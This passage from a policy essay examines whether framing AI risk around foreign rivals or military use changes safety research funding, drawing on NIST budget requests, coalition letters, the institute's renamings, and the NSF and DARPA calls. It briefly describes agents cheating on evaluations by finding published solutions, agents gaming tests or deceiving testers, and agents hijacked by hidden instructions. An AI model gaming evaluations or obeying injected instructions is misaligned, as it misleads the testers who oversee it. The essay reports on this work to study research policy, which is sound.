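where s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money on offer and n is the number of competitors the scientist expects. W is the expected benefit and C is the cost of entering. More money raises V, and less similarity lowers it. By comparing who applied to many different calls, Myers could estimate how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

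Scientists needed about four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change of direction. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses are both within one standard deviation of the average next project.

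Similarity mattered far more than money in the raw data too. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

If AI safety researchers behave like this, a modest funding call on foreign sabotage will mostly attract people who already study something close to it. But they may be more flexible than biomedical researchers. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas an interpretability researcher can often take up a new question with the same computers and much of the same code. People entering the field also have little past work to abandon. Redirecting research therefore probably takes less money in AI safety than in medicine, though how much less is unknown, and a framing might influence newcomers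 more than established researchers.

Targeted calls are expensive, but Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, whose work could more than repay the extra cost. However, Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. A funder that wants quick results after adopting a new framing has good reason to find researchers who already do the work it wants, and a change in the list of grant recipients may be the clearest sign that it has done so.

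Political demands can also become less specific before they reach researchers. During the Zika outbreak, Congress named the virus in its NIH spending bill as a subject it wanted researched. The NIH call that included a Zika vaccine also covered many resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so their own priorities get mixed with those of Congress. A similar process in AI could turn a politician's demand for work on Chinese models into a call for work on hidden behaviour in any model. That research would be nearly as useful to somebody worried about misalignment as to the politician.

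### Relabelling

Relabelling is a likely response whenever a funder's vocabulary changes, because rewriting an abstract is much easier than redirecting a laboratory. Economists were able to measure relabelling by businesses in China, where companies received large tax cuts if their spending on research and development passed a threshold. Reported spending rose, and *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the reported total. The share among grant applicants could be very different, because they have to convince reviewers who know the field, while a company has to put a number on a tax form. But the companies also did more real research, so evidence of relabelling doesn't rule out a real change in the work.

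Political pressure can change how scientists describe their work in grant applications. In 2003, members of Congress questioned several NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and NIH then received a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex and drug use. NIH defended them all, and none lost its funding. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed the 162 researchers involved. Half of the 82 who replied said they had removed potentially controversial words from later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Some reported that NIH staff had advised them to make such changes.

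About a quarter of Kempner's respondents changed more than their vocabulary. About 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had reframed studies, for example by studying less controversial people. These figures may be too high if the researchers most affected were the most likely to reply. Still, they are good evidence that political attention can change research even when the funder doesn't move any money.

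In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) tried to separate wording from substance in economics. In February 2025, news organisations reported that American agencies were screening research for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money then became less likely than other American economists to use the words in discussing gender, race or the environment. The difference was about 2.5 percentage points, which is substantial because only about 11% of papers in the whole sample used the words this way. It also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so fear of losing a particular grant is unlikely to explain all of it.

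About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. This suggests that some economists changed topic, but the count would also exclude a paper on gender that avoided every listed word. The overall result is also fragile. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of by the universities of the whole team, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

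Changes of wording can also distort the totals that funders publish. In 2025, NIH told its staff to ask some grant holders to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion. Because NIH uses software to sort grants into categories by their text, the edits affected its statistics. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed continuing projects that NIH had counted as minority health research. Of those with unchanged summaries, 99.4% stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although these projects kept their funding. Projects that dropped out this way accounted for about a fifth of an apparent $554 million fall in minority health research funding.

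It is less clear whether the research itself changed. Xie and colleagues had reviewers compare the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a population. In 49 of them, the edits had altered the stated aims, which looks like more than a change of wording. But of 17 projects they checked that had lost the category despite strong earlier evidence of work on a minority population, eight still had a clinical trial under way that named the population in its entry criteria.

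Records of AI safety funding could contain the same error. If a group that studied "deceptive" models began to call them "compromised", a database that uses software to assign topics might reclassify its grant from alignment to security. A graph of the data would then show a shift in funding that had not happened. The wording of the group's later papers would be an imperfect check, since *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* notes that researchers may use the wording of successful applications as a template for their articles. The experiments are a better check. If the group is still testing the same models for the same behaviour in the same way, the new framing has probably changed only the description.

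### The NIST funding letters

An example of relabelling in AI policy comes from a coalition that writes to Congress each year about the budget of NIST, which houses the US institute. It reuses much of its previous letter, so the changes are easy to find.

| Fiscal year | Date of letter | Signatories | Request | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | April 2024 | 88 | An extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing | Responsible development and deployment of AI |
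| 2026 | May 2025 | 24 | The same $47.7 million | Preventing misuse by people who threaten public safety and national security |
| 2027 | April 2026 | 26 | More than the existing $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million is for the US institute | Keeping the country's "edge" in AI |

Between 2024 and 2025, the coalition changed its justification for the funding but not the request itself. In the 2024 letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped to organise, the $47.7 million would build a foundation for responsible AI. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025), the same sum would help to prevent misuse "by those who seek to undermine our public safety and our national security". A footnote explains that NIST had not yet submitted a budget for 2026, so the coalition was still using the agency's request from March 2024. This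 is almost pure relabelling, since the new justification is a controller framing but the description of the work is word for word the same.

The 2026 letter is harder to classify. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked Congress to fund NIST's work on interpretability and testing, among other things, to maintain the American "edge". Neither earlier letter mentioned interpretability, but its appearance here is weak evidence that international competition had created a new demand for it, because the coalition requested no separate sum for it and may only have been listing things that NIST does. An argument about national advantage is also not quite a controller framing, because it favours one controller without describing any harm another would do. The letter also keeps much of the older case. It still opens with "responsible innovation", and its passage about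 measuring risks and protecting the public has hardly changed since 2024.

The appeal to American leadership was also an old one. All three letters end with it, and other supporters of the US institute had used it from the beginning. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Young in late 2023, senators requested $10 million for the institute, partly to maintain the country's lead in AI. The Office of Representative Haley Stevens (2024) announced a similar request from House members under a headline about American leadership. NIST would have used that money to hire experts in capability evaluation and in red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Later in 2024, the software trade association SIIA joined more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to make the institute permanent, partly to prevent other countries from setting global AI standards. In 2026, the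 coalition moved national competition from the end of the letter to the beginning.

The coalition's membership also changed. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026, while Anthropic signed only in 2025. About ten organisations signed every year. The smaller group might have preferred different arguments even if nothing had changed in Washington. The new arguments are less likely to have driven the companies away, since a warning about national security is unlikely to have put off Palantir.

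Funding for the US institute changed much less than the reasons people gave for funding it. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024, extended that arrangement through 2025 and allocated $10 million for 2026. The coalition's new wording may have made no difference to the amount, or it may have helped prevent a cut, since the administration had proposed reducing NIST's budget for 2026.

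## The foreign rival: US government money for evaluations

The US institute offers the best American test of whether fear of a foreign rival changes safety research, because it has evaluated AI models under two presidents with very different views of AI. Its parent agency, NIST, must also send Congress a yearly budget request that breaks each proposed increase down into categories such as staff, grants and equipment. These requests follow much the same format each year, so a change between years is stronger evidence than a few quotations picked from speeches.

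### Three budget requests

In March 2024, under President Biden, NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI in fiscal year 2025. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* says the money was meant to advance "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trust". NIST wanted better ways to test AI systems for safety, security and bias. The US institute would write guidelines for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" and encourage work on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. NIST's case for the money mentioned other countries only as partners. Elsewhere, the document names China and Germany as countries that are investing heavily in their own measurement institutes.

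This is closer to a system framing than to a controller framing, but not purely so, because a dangerous capability, such as giving good advice on chemical weapons, does most of its harm when a dangerous person uses it.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, the first of President Trump's second term, included "U.S. dominance in AI technologies" among the agency's aims for AI but listed no proposed increases. The research account, which pays for NIST's AI work, had no separate line for the US institute. NIST proposed to cut its laboratory programmes by 17% from their 2024 level, and said the cuts would let it invest in priorities including AI.

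A year later, in April 2026, NIST asked for $16.053 million more for the US institute, partly to promote American "dominance over foreign competitors". Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* described the United States as "in a battle for global leadership" in new technologies. The institute would test American and foreign systems for threats to national security, analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess how far AI had progressed around the world. No other part of NIST would get an increase, and the agency's total budget would fall by more than half, or by 28% excluding projects that Congress had added.

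Dominance is not a safety goal, since a trade official might find it useful to test how well a Chinese model writes software even if the model were harmless. But the same paragraph of the request also covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and weaknesses in Chinese models. Those dangers come from whoever controls the AI, whether a criminal or a rival state, so the request combines a safety concern about who controls AI with an argument about national advantage.

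| | 2025 request | 2026 request | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase for AI | $47.7 million | None | $16.053 million |
| Recipient | The US institute and NIST's other AI research | – | The US institute |
| Stated aim | AI "safety and trust" | American "dominance" in AI | "Dominance over foreign competitors" |
| New posts | 44 | None | 34 |
| Pay and benefits | $5.7 million (12%) | – | $5.1 million (32%) |
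| Grants | $14.0 million (29%) | – | $0.829 million (5%) |
| Research contracts | $13.5 million (28%) | – | $3.0 million (18%) |
| Measure of success | Benchmarks evaluated in new testbeds | – | Published reports on frontier models |

The 2025 and 2027 increases are not quite comparable. NIST did not divide the $47.7 million between the institute and its other AI research, whereas all of the $16.053 million was for the institute. Some of the differences in the table may come from comparing the budget of a broad research programme with that of a testing team.

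### What the new money would buy

The two plans differ most in how much of the money NIST would pass on to others. Grants and research contracts would have taken up 58% of the increase under the 2025 plan and would take up 24% under the 2027 plan. They account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two increases, while staff costs are similar in both plans.

For university researchers, $14.0 million in grants would have been significant. By a rough estimate, NSF's computer science directorate awards half that, $7 million a year, in interpretability grants. NIST did not promise to spend any of its grants on interpretability, but academics who study AI safety could have applied to another funder. The $829,000 in the 2027 plan is little more than half of one award under AI Forge, the DARPA and NSF call.

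NIST planned to increase its grant spending across AI, quantum science and biotechnology combined from $11.6 million in 2025 to $27.5 million in 2026. The small share for grants in the institute's increase therefore looks like a decision about the institute in particular, though not necessarily about China. A team that tests whether unreleased models can help with cyberattacks has good reason to employ its own people, whoever it expects the attackers to be.

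The planned staff also changed. In the 2025 plan, NIST wanted to hire 44 people, including 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. In the 2027 plan, it wanted five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two senior specialists in cyber offence, among others, but no social scientists. This seems to reflect the change of framing. Social scientists can study bias and how AI affects people, which the 2025 plan included, and specialists in cyber offence can judge whether a model would help a hostile state break into a network.

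Some of the change may only reflect how the field developed. By 2026, evaluating language models had become a recognised occupation, and NIST planned to hire two people as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies use. The loss of the social scientists also does little to help choose between the two framings, because it takes little away from research on whether advanced systems might misbehave. They would probably have studied discrimination and public trust more than hidden goals or loss of control.

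The measures of success suggest a change in the kind of work NIST wanted. For the 2025 increase, NIST would have counted the benchmarks it evaluated using new testbeds, aiming for three in the first year and 12 in the fifth. Without the money, it expected to evaluate none. Evaluating a benchmark means checking whether it is a good test, for example whether its questions measure the ability they are supposed to measure. The results would have been useful to anyone who tests AI.

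NIST would measure the results of the 2027 funding increase by counting the reports it publishes on frontier models, the most capable ones available. It promised eight reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five from 2029. That is about $4 million for each extra report in the first year, though the money would also pay for equipment and expertise. Officials can learn what they need to know about a model from a report on it, but the report goes out of date when the developer releases the next model. An institute judged by how many reports it publishes has more incentive to run the tests it already has than to find out whether they work.

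### Free speech and American values

NIST divided the 2027 increase into $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

The $5 million is hard to assign to either framing. If a Chinese model repeats the Communist Party's account of history because its developer trained it to, the danger comes from the controller. If an American model leans towards one party because of an accident of training that its developer never noticed, the fault is in the system. If the developer chose the lean, officials who object to it disagree with the developer about values. Asking all three models the same questions could measure the political content of their answers, but it would not show which explanation was right. Finding that out would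 require examining the training or the model's internal workings, which is closer to interpretability research than anything else NIST described in the request.

This interest in political content began before the request. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had revised the agreement for outside researchers working with the US institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The change is good evidence of what NIST wanted to be associated with, but much weaker evidence that research changed, because agreements of this kind let a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with its partners but not give them money. A university group could therefore sign the new version and continue experiments that somebody else was paying for.

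### From request to obligation

Neither increase had become law by early December 2026. In March 2025, Congress extended the previous year's funding instead of providing the $47.7 million. NIST requested no increase for 2026, but the statement accompanying that year's spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI research and measurement. This included up to $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the US institute. President Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

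| Fiscal year | AI at NIST | Obligations | The US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0 million provided | $38.2 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | $56.0 million provided | $70.0 million planned | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $73.0 million requested | – | $27 million or $28 million requested |

The amount of money the law allowed the institute therefore stayed the same when its stated purpose changed from safety to competition. The change may still have protected the institute, which was closely associated with the previous administration.

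Obligations give a misleading picture of the change in funding. NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI money in 2025. It then planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, 83% more than the year before, although Congress had raised the funding by only about 10%. The 2026 plan exceeds that year's appropriation by $14.0 million. Most or all of that must be money left over from 2025, since NIST left a similar amount, $12.8 million, unspent that year. A graph of obligations alone would therefore show spending on AI nearly doubling in the year after the institute's first renaming, mostly because NIST had been slow to spend the year before.

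NIST did not give a reason for the slow spending, but staffing is a plausible one. NIST had 81 posts for AI in 2025 but used the equivalent of only 67 full-time workers. In its 2026 request, it attributed lower spending in several other fields, including cybersecurity, to workforce changes in 2025.

Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. In the 2025 request, NIST put its existing AI work at $35.0 million and 28 posts. Two years later, it listed $51.0 million and 81 posts for 2025, even though Congress had kept NIST's research account, excluding earmarks, at $857.2 million. NIST had probably changed what it counted as AI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, notes that the 2027 request divided the research account into seven new programmes.

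#### Why the institute's total is $27 million or $28 million

The two totals for the institute in 2027 come from the same request. NIST added the $16 million increase to an existing $11 million and got $27 million. Two months later, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST officials, showed the institute growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The extra million is an adjustment for inflation. The House Science Committee explains that NIST's total AI funding would rise by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is for the institute and $0.947 million covers rising costs. The slides apparently assign the whole increase to the institute.

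The lower figure is probably more accurate. If the $11 million base is the $10 million from Congress plus the same $0.947 million adjustment, the total is $10 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27.0 million, and the slides include the adjustment twice. NIST's documents do not confirm this, but it would explain why an institute with a $10 million allowance had an $11 million base.

The institute's existing budget and the part of the increase meant for rapid testing are both $11 million, so the two can be confused. The committee's briefing conflates them when it describes the increase as including "a base of $11 million".

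Whichever total is right, the institute would have more than a third of NIST's AI money in 2027, compared with about a fifth in 2026. The rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million. If Congress agreed, this would shift the mix of research away from general measurement science and towards testing particular models.

#### What Congress has done about 2027

Congress had not agreed on spending by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. Their slides give no House figure for the institute. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November.

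A temporary law keeps the government running until the two chambers agree. It expires on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled. Such laws usually hold agencies to roughly the previous year's funding, so the institute probably began fiscal year 2027 with no increase.

A separate bill would give the institute a permanent basis in law. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had voted for it unanimously. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's recent allowance but less than the administration requested for 2027. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

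In arguing for this bill, Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, cited the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI and said the institute needed adequate funding. The committee's official summary describes the institute's role as evaluating risks to national and economic security while supporting American leadership. The committee voted unanimously for the institute, which began as Biden's AI Safety Institute. That vote is the best sign so far that framing the issue around who controls AI has helped the institute politically.

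But other supporters gave older reasons. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work to promote "responsible innovation", much as the institute's supporters had in 2024. A Republican worried about Beijing and a Democrat worried about unsafe products could vote for the same bill, so if the institute gets its increase, we can't tell from the vote alone which worry was responsible.

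### Two renamings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with a new mandate. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little besides the name seems to have changed.

Under the 2025 budget request, the institute was to work with industry, universities and civil society on "safe development and responsible use of AI". On its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is first of all industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial systems. It is also to compare American and "adversary" systems, look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, follow the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state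 of international competition. It must also protect American companies from burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which is trade policy rather than safety research.

The mandate leaves less room for research on dangers that come from the AI system itself. When the institute tests for threats to national security, it must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are mostly harms that people might cause with a model that obeyed them. The duty to look for covert behaviour, which would suit research on hidden goals very well, applies only to adversaries' systems. Research on an American model that had learned to deceive its developer would have to fall under a more general part of the mandate, such as the institute's work on security guidelines.

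NIST does not define "demonstrable", so much depends on how its staff read it. Deception that testers observe in an experiment is demonstrable, but a future model's predicted escape from human control is not, at least until researchers can show a smaller version of the problem. The word could therefore favour experiments on today's models over theoretical work on later ones, without excluding misalignment.

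The institute had partly adopted a controller framing before June 2025. In January of that year, still under its original name, it released a second draft of its main guidelines for AI developers, on managing the risk of misuse. It was already worried about criminals and terrorists. The new mandate added the rival state, both as a maker of models that Americans might use and as a competitor to beat.

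#### The order on "Super Intelligence"

The second renaming followed an executive order of September 2026 that told every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The government uses the term for existing software, such as programs that answer questions about tax forms, as well as for hypothetical systems. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

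Agencies adopted the new term at different speeds. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, found from internal documents and recordings of meetings that top NASA officials pressed staff to change the agency's communications and digital systems quickly. NIST was quick too. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), dates from 2017 but was last changed on 30 September 2026 and now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term in December, even though Trump had called people who did not use the new one "the enemy".

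For the US institute, this looks like pure relabelling. In April 2026, NIST described the institute's job as testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current page uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term fits neither framing, because it describes how capable a system is supposed to be, not where any danger comes from.

The order could still mislead anyone who studies federal research by keyword search. Without any change in the research, mentions of "artificial intelligence" in NIST's new publications would fall steeply after September 2026, and the rise in mentions of "superintelligence" would look like a surge of interest in a subject that few agencies had mentioned before.

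The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would rename the institute again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That would restore the initials CAISI, with "security" in place of the earlier "standards".

### Whose models the institute tests

The institute's publications are a better guide to its work than its name. NIST keeps a running list of them, together with news and agreements. Since the renaming in June 2025, the listed items that deal with research or testing fall roughly into these groups:

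| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 4 |
| Evaluations devoted to American models | 0 |
| Joint work with the UK institute | 1 |
| Methods and good practice for models from anywhere | 6 |

The four evaluations cover several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the company Z.ai. Before the renaming, the institute had published tests of American models. In late 2024, for example, it worked with the UK institute to test OpenAI's o1 before its release. Its published tests therefore went from American models to Chinese ones, as one would expect from its new mandate.

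The published record probably exaggerates the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro and both GLM models have open weights, so the institute can download and test them without permission and publish whatever it finds. Leading American developers mostly keep their weights private. The institute tests their models under voluntary agreements, and a company that lets the government look for weaknesses in an unreleased product has an interest in keeping the results private. One item on the list describes the institute's collaboration with these developers, and it could cover a good deal of testing that outsiders have no way to count.

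The planned measure of success would make this imbalance worse. If NIST has to publish eight reports a year on frontier models, open Chinese models are the easiest subjects. Three of the four evaluations of Chinese models came out in 2026, close to the four reports that NIST expected to publish in 2027 without an increase.

What the institute tests for matters at least as much as whose models it tests. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered performance, cost, how easily the models could be tricked into giving harmful answers, how often they repeated the Chinese government's claims, and how often hidden instructions could hijack an agent built on them. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than those built on American models. This kind of hijacking is a danger from the system itself and can occur without anyone in Beijing intending it.

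The hijacking tests predated the concern with China. The institute published work on improving them in January 2025, before either renaming. In this case, the new framing seems to have led the institute to apply an existing method to new models, so the models being tested changed more than the research did. Developers anywhere could use the results to build agents that are harder to hijack.

### Work on how models behave

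Rivalry with China explains the largest group of publications in the table least well. NIST lists work on the statistics of evaluations, on monitoring models after their release, and on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what its user could do without it. The uplift work matters most to people worried about malicious users, while the rest would be useful to almost anyone who tests AI.

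The institute also continued to work with foreign governments on testing. This work includes advice on measuring AI from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Like the US institute, the network dropped "safety" from its name but kept discussing how to test models.

Two publications deal more directly with the behaviour of AI systems. One is "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a post on the institute's research blog. An agent cheats when it gets a high score in a way the testers did not intend. For instance, an agent asked to break into a practice computer might search the internet for a published solution instead of finding the weakness itself. The testers then overestimate the agent's hacking skill, and the agent has done something nobody wanted. This is a danger from the system, because even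 a trusted controller would face it.

The other is a set of practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Plans for incidents at that stage are useful even if every user is honest, because the system hasn't reached the public yet. They could also cover a break-in by a foreign intelligence service, so the subject doesn't belong wholly to either framing. Still, an institute whose mandate focuses on security and competition published the practices after the order on superintelligence.

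An official who cared only about China could have paid for both, because cheating makes it impossible to tell whether an American model is really ahead of a Chinese one, and an accident at an American laboratory could end the country's lead. This is a serious problem for the claim that focusing on who controls AI drives out research on how systems behave, since good tests require some understanding of that behaviour, whatever the tests are for.

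The framing may still affect how far the research goes. To compare two countries' models, the institute needs to detect cheating and correct the scores, but it does not need to know why training produced a model that cheats, whether the model would also cheat when the stakes are higher, or how to train one that doesn't cheat. Somebody worried about the system itself would want those answers. Finding them would take longer than writing a report on the latest model. University researchers would be well placed to do this work, but the 2027 increase includes only $829,000 in grants.

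## The military operator: US calls for interpretability and control research

University researchers may find more money elsewhere in the federal government. NSF has taken part in two research programmes on whether AI systems behave as intended, and it gave very different reasons for them. In 2023 it offered grants to make AI safe in settings such as hospitals, finance and self-driving cars. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 it joined DARPA in AI Forge, which aims to give American forces AI they can rely on.

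AI Forge concerns AI controlled by people the government favours, whereas the US institute's latest budget request concerns AI controlled by people the government fears. A government that trusts the people directing an AI system still has to worry about the system itself, so research for a trusted military operator might look a lot like research for someone who thinks the danger comes from the system.

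### The two calls side by side

The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) frames safety almost entirely as a problem with the system itself. NSF wanted to prevent "undesirable system behaviors", from crashes and overconfident predictions to "competently achieving unintended objectives". It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proposal about foreign saboteurs would have been ineligible.

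DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, describes the problem as a gap between commercial AI and what military missions demand. Those missions involve life-or-death decisions, sometimes made too fast for ordinary human oversight. DARPA argues that companies neglect the research needed to close this gap because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The stated goal is "American AI dominance" built on secure and reliable systems.

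| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | AI Forge (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | AI fails or pursues unintended goals in high-stakes settings | Commercial AI is not dependable enough for military missions |
| Topics | Robustness, monitoring and interpretability, but not security against adversaries | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack |
| Who chose the topics | NSF, around goals it shared with two philanthropies | The White House, then AI companies and defence and intelligence agencies |
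| Who picks the winners | NSF | A governing council |
| Who may apply | US universities and non-profit research organisations | US universities and military academies |
| Lead researchers | No citizenship rule in the call | US citizens or permanent residents |
| Proposals per university | No limit | One per cycle |
| Award size | Up to $800,000 or up to $1.5 million | $750,000 to $3 million or more planned; $1.5 million cap in the first cycle |
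| Duration | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Results | Yearly reports and a public summary | A demonstration and, normally, open-source licensing |

NSF and DARPA raise many of the same technical problems. DARPA's version of NSF's unintended objectives is "goal misgeneralization", in which an ability that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. NSF worried about systems that report unjustified confidence, and DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help. Both agencies consider fixed tests a poor guide to how a system will behave in use, and they both invited research on models' internal workings.

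DARPA's call is more explicit about misalignment than NSF's. It discusses testing for deception, agents whose learned goals diverge from what the operator intends, and agents that realise they are in a test and game it. NSF's call mentions none of these. Some of the difference probably comes from the three years between the calls, during which researchers learned much more about how language models and agents misbehave.

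Neither government agency chose its topics alone. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch NSF's review process and read the reviewers' anonymised comments, though they had no say in the awards. Open Philanthropy also gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a grant it filed under potential risks from advanced AI. If that money was part of the $20 million NSF planned to award, a philanthropy worried about misalignment paid for a quarter of the programme. The call is therefore weaker evidence of what NSF would have funded by itself than it appears.

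### What the 2023 programme funded

The National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to make about nine awards a year in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, totaling $10 million a year. That is under 2% of the $636 million it planned to spend on AI in 2024. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each.

The $10.9 million probably covers only part of the programme, because it is close to what NSF planned for one of the two years. If NSF kept to its plan, the final total was around $20 million. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", so the other grants should be easier to find in its award records than most safety grants.

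Most of the 11 projects concern subjects one might not expect from the call: robots, vehicles, power grids or the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to invent rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software. A Princeton team wanted to intervene when robots or self-driving cars were about to do something unsafe. Only the Harvard project is explicitly about generative AI such as ChatGPT, though one at UCLA and the University of Illinois, on AI that generates sequences, comes close.

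None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although NSF had invited work on it. Each summary is only a sentence or two long, so some teams may have done such work anyway. The $10.9 million funded system safety in a broad engineering sense, and much of that work would be more useful to a car maker than to a company training language models. Counting the whole sum as funding for understanding or containing advanced AI would greatly overstate that funding.

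A system framing does not automatically pay for research on misaligned models. NSF's wording was broad enough to cover that research, but it also let established groups in robotics and control engineering win most of the awards. Myers's findings on medical research would predict much the same result, since scientists tend to apply to calls close to their earlier work.

### From one sentence to a programme

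AI Forge began with a sentence in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. As DARPA quotes it, the plan proposed "a technology development program led by DARPA", in collaboration with the US institute and NSF, to advance interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack).

Before the plan appeared, the Federation of American Scientists had already urged the White House to make AI assurance and security a research priority in it, and cited DARPA as an example of an agency that could help. People who already wanted this research may therefore have found a national security argument that the administration would accept. DARPA consulted the people who wrote the plan as it designed AI Forge, but it has not explained why they chose these three areas.

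Military and intelligence agencies had also funded related work for years. DARPA's Explainable AI programme and IARPA's TrojAI, which looked for backdoors planted in models, both date from the late 2010s. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's investment in AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion, most of it presumably unrelated to safety, and describes a later initiative on trustworthiness. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes DARPA-funded work with New York University on benchmarks for the robustness and accuracy of language models.

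In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, which it does not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each of the plan's three areas. The companies had an interest in the outcome because they could use the research that universities would be doing. DARPA advertises the programme to companies as a way to gain credibility on national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI.

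On 1 June, DARPA published the challenges and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 universities replied within three weeks, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". That claim is too strong, because replying was an easy decision for a university research office. A reply took at most eight pages, committed nobody to anything and put the university on a list of possible partners.

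The list suggests that military sponsorship did not deter universities. Of the 15 institutions in NSF's 11 safety projects, 12 appear among AI Forge's 129 participants, including Berkeley, Harvard and the University of Michigan. The exceptions are Princeton, the University of South Carolina and Augusta University's research institute. But a list this long includes most large research universities, and a vice president's signature is weak evidence that the researchers who won NSF's grants want to work for DARPA.

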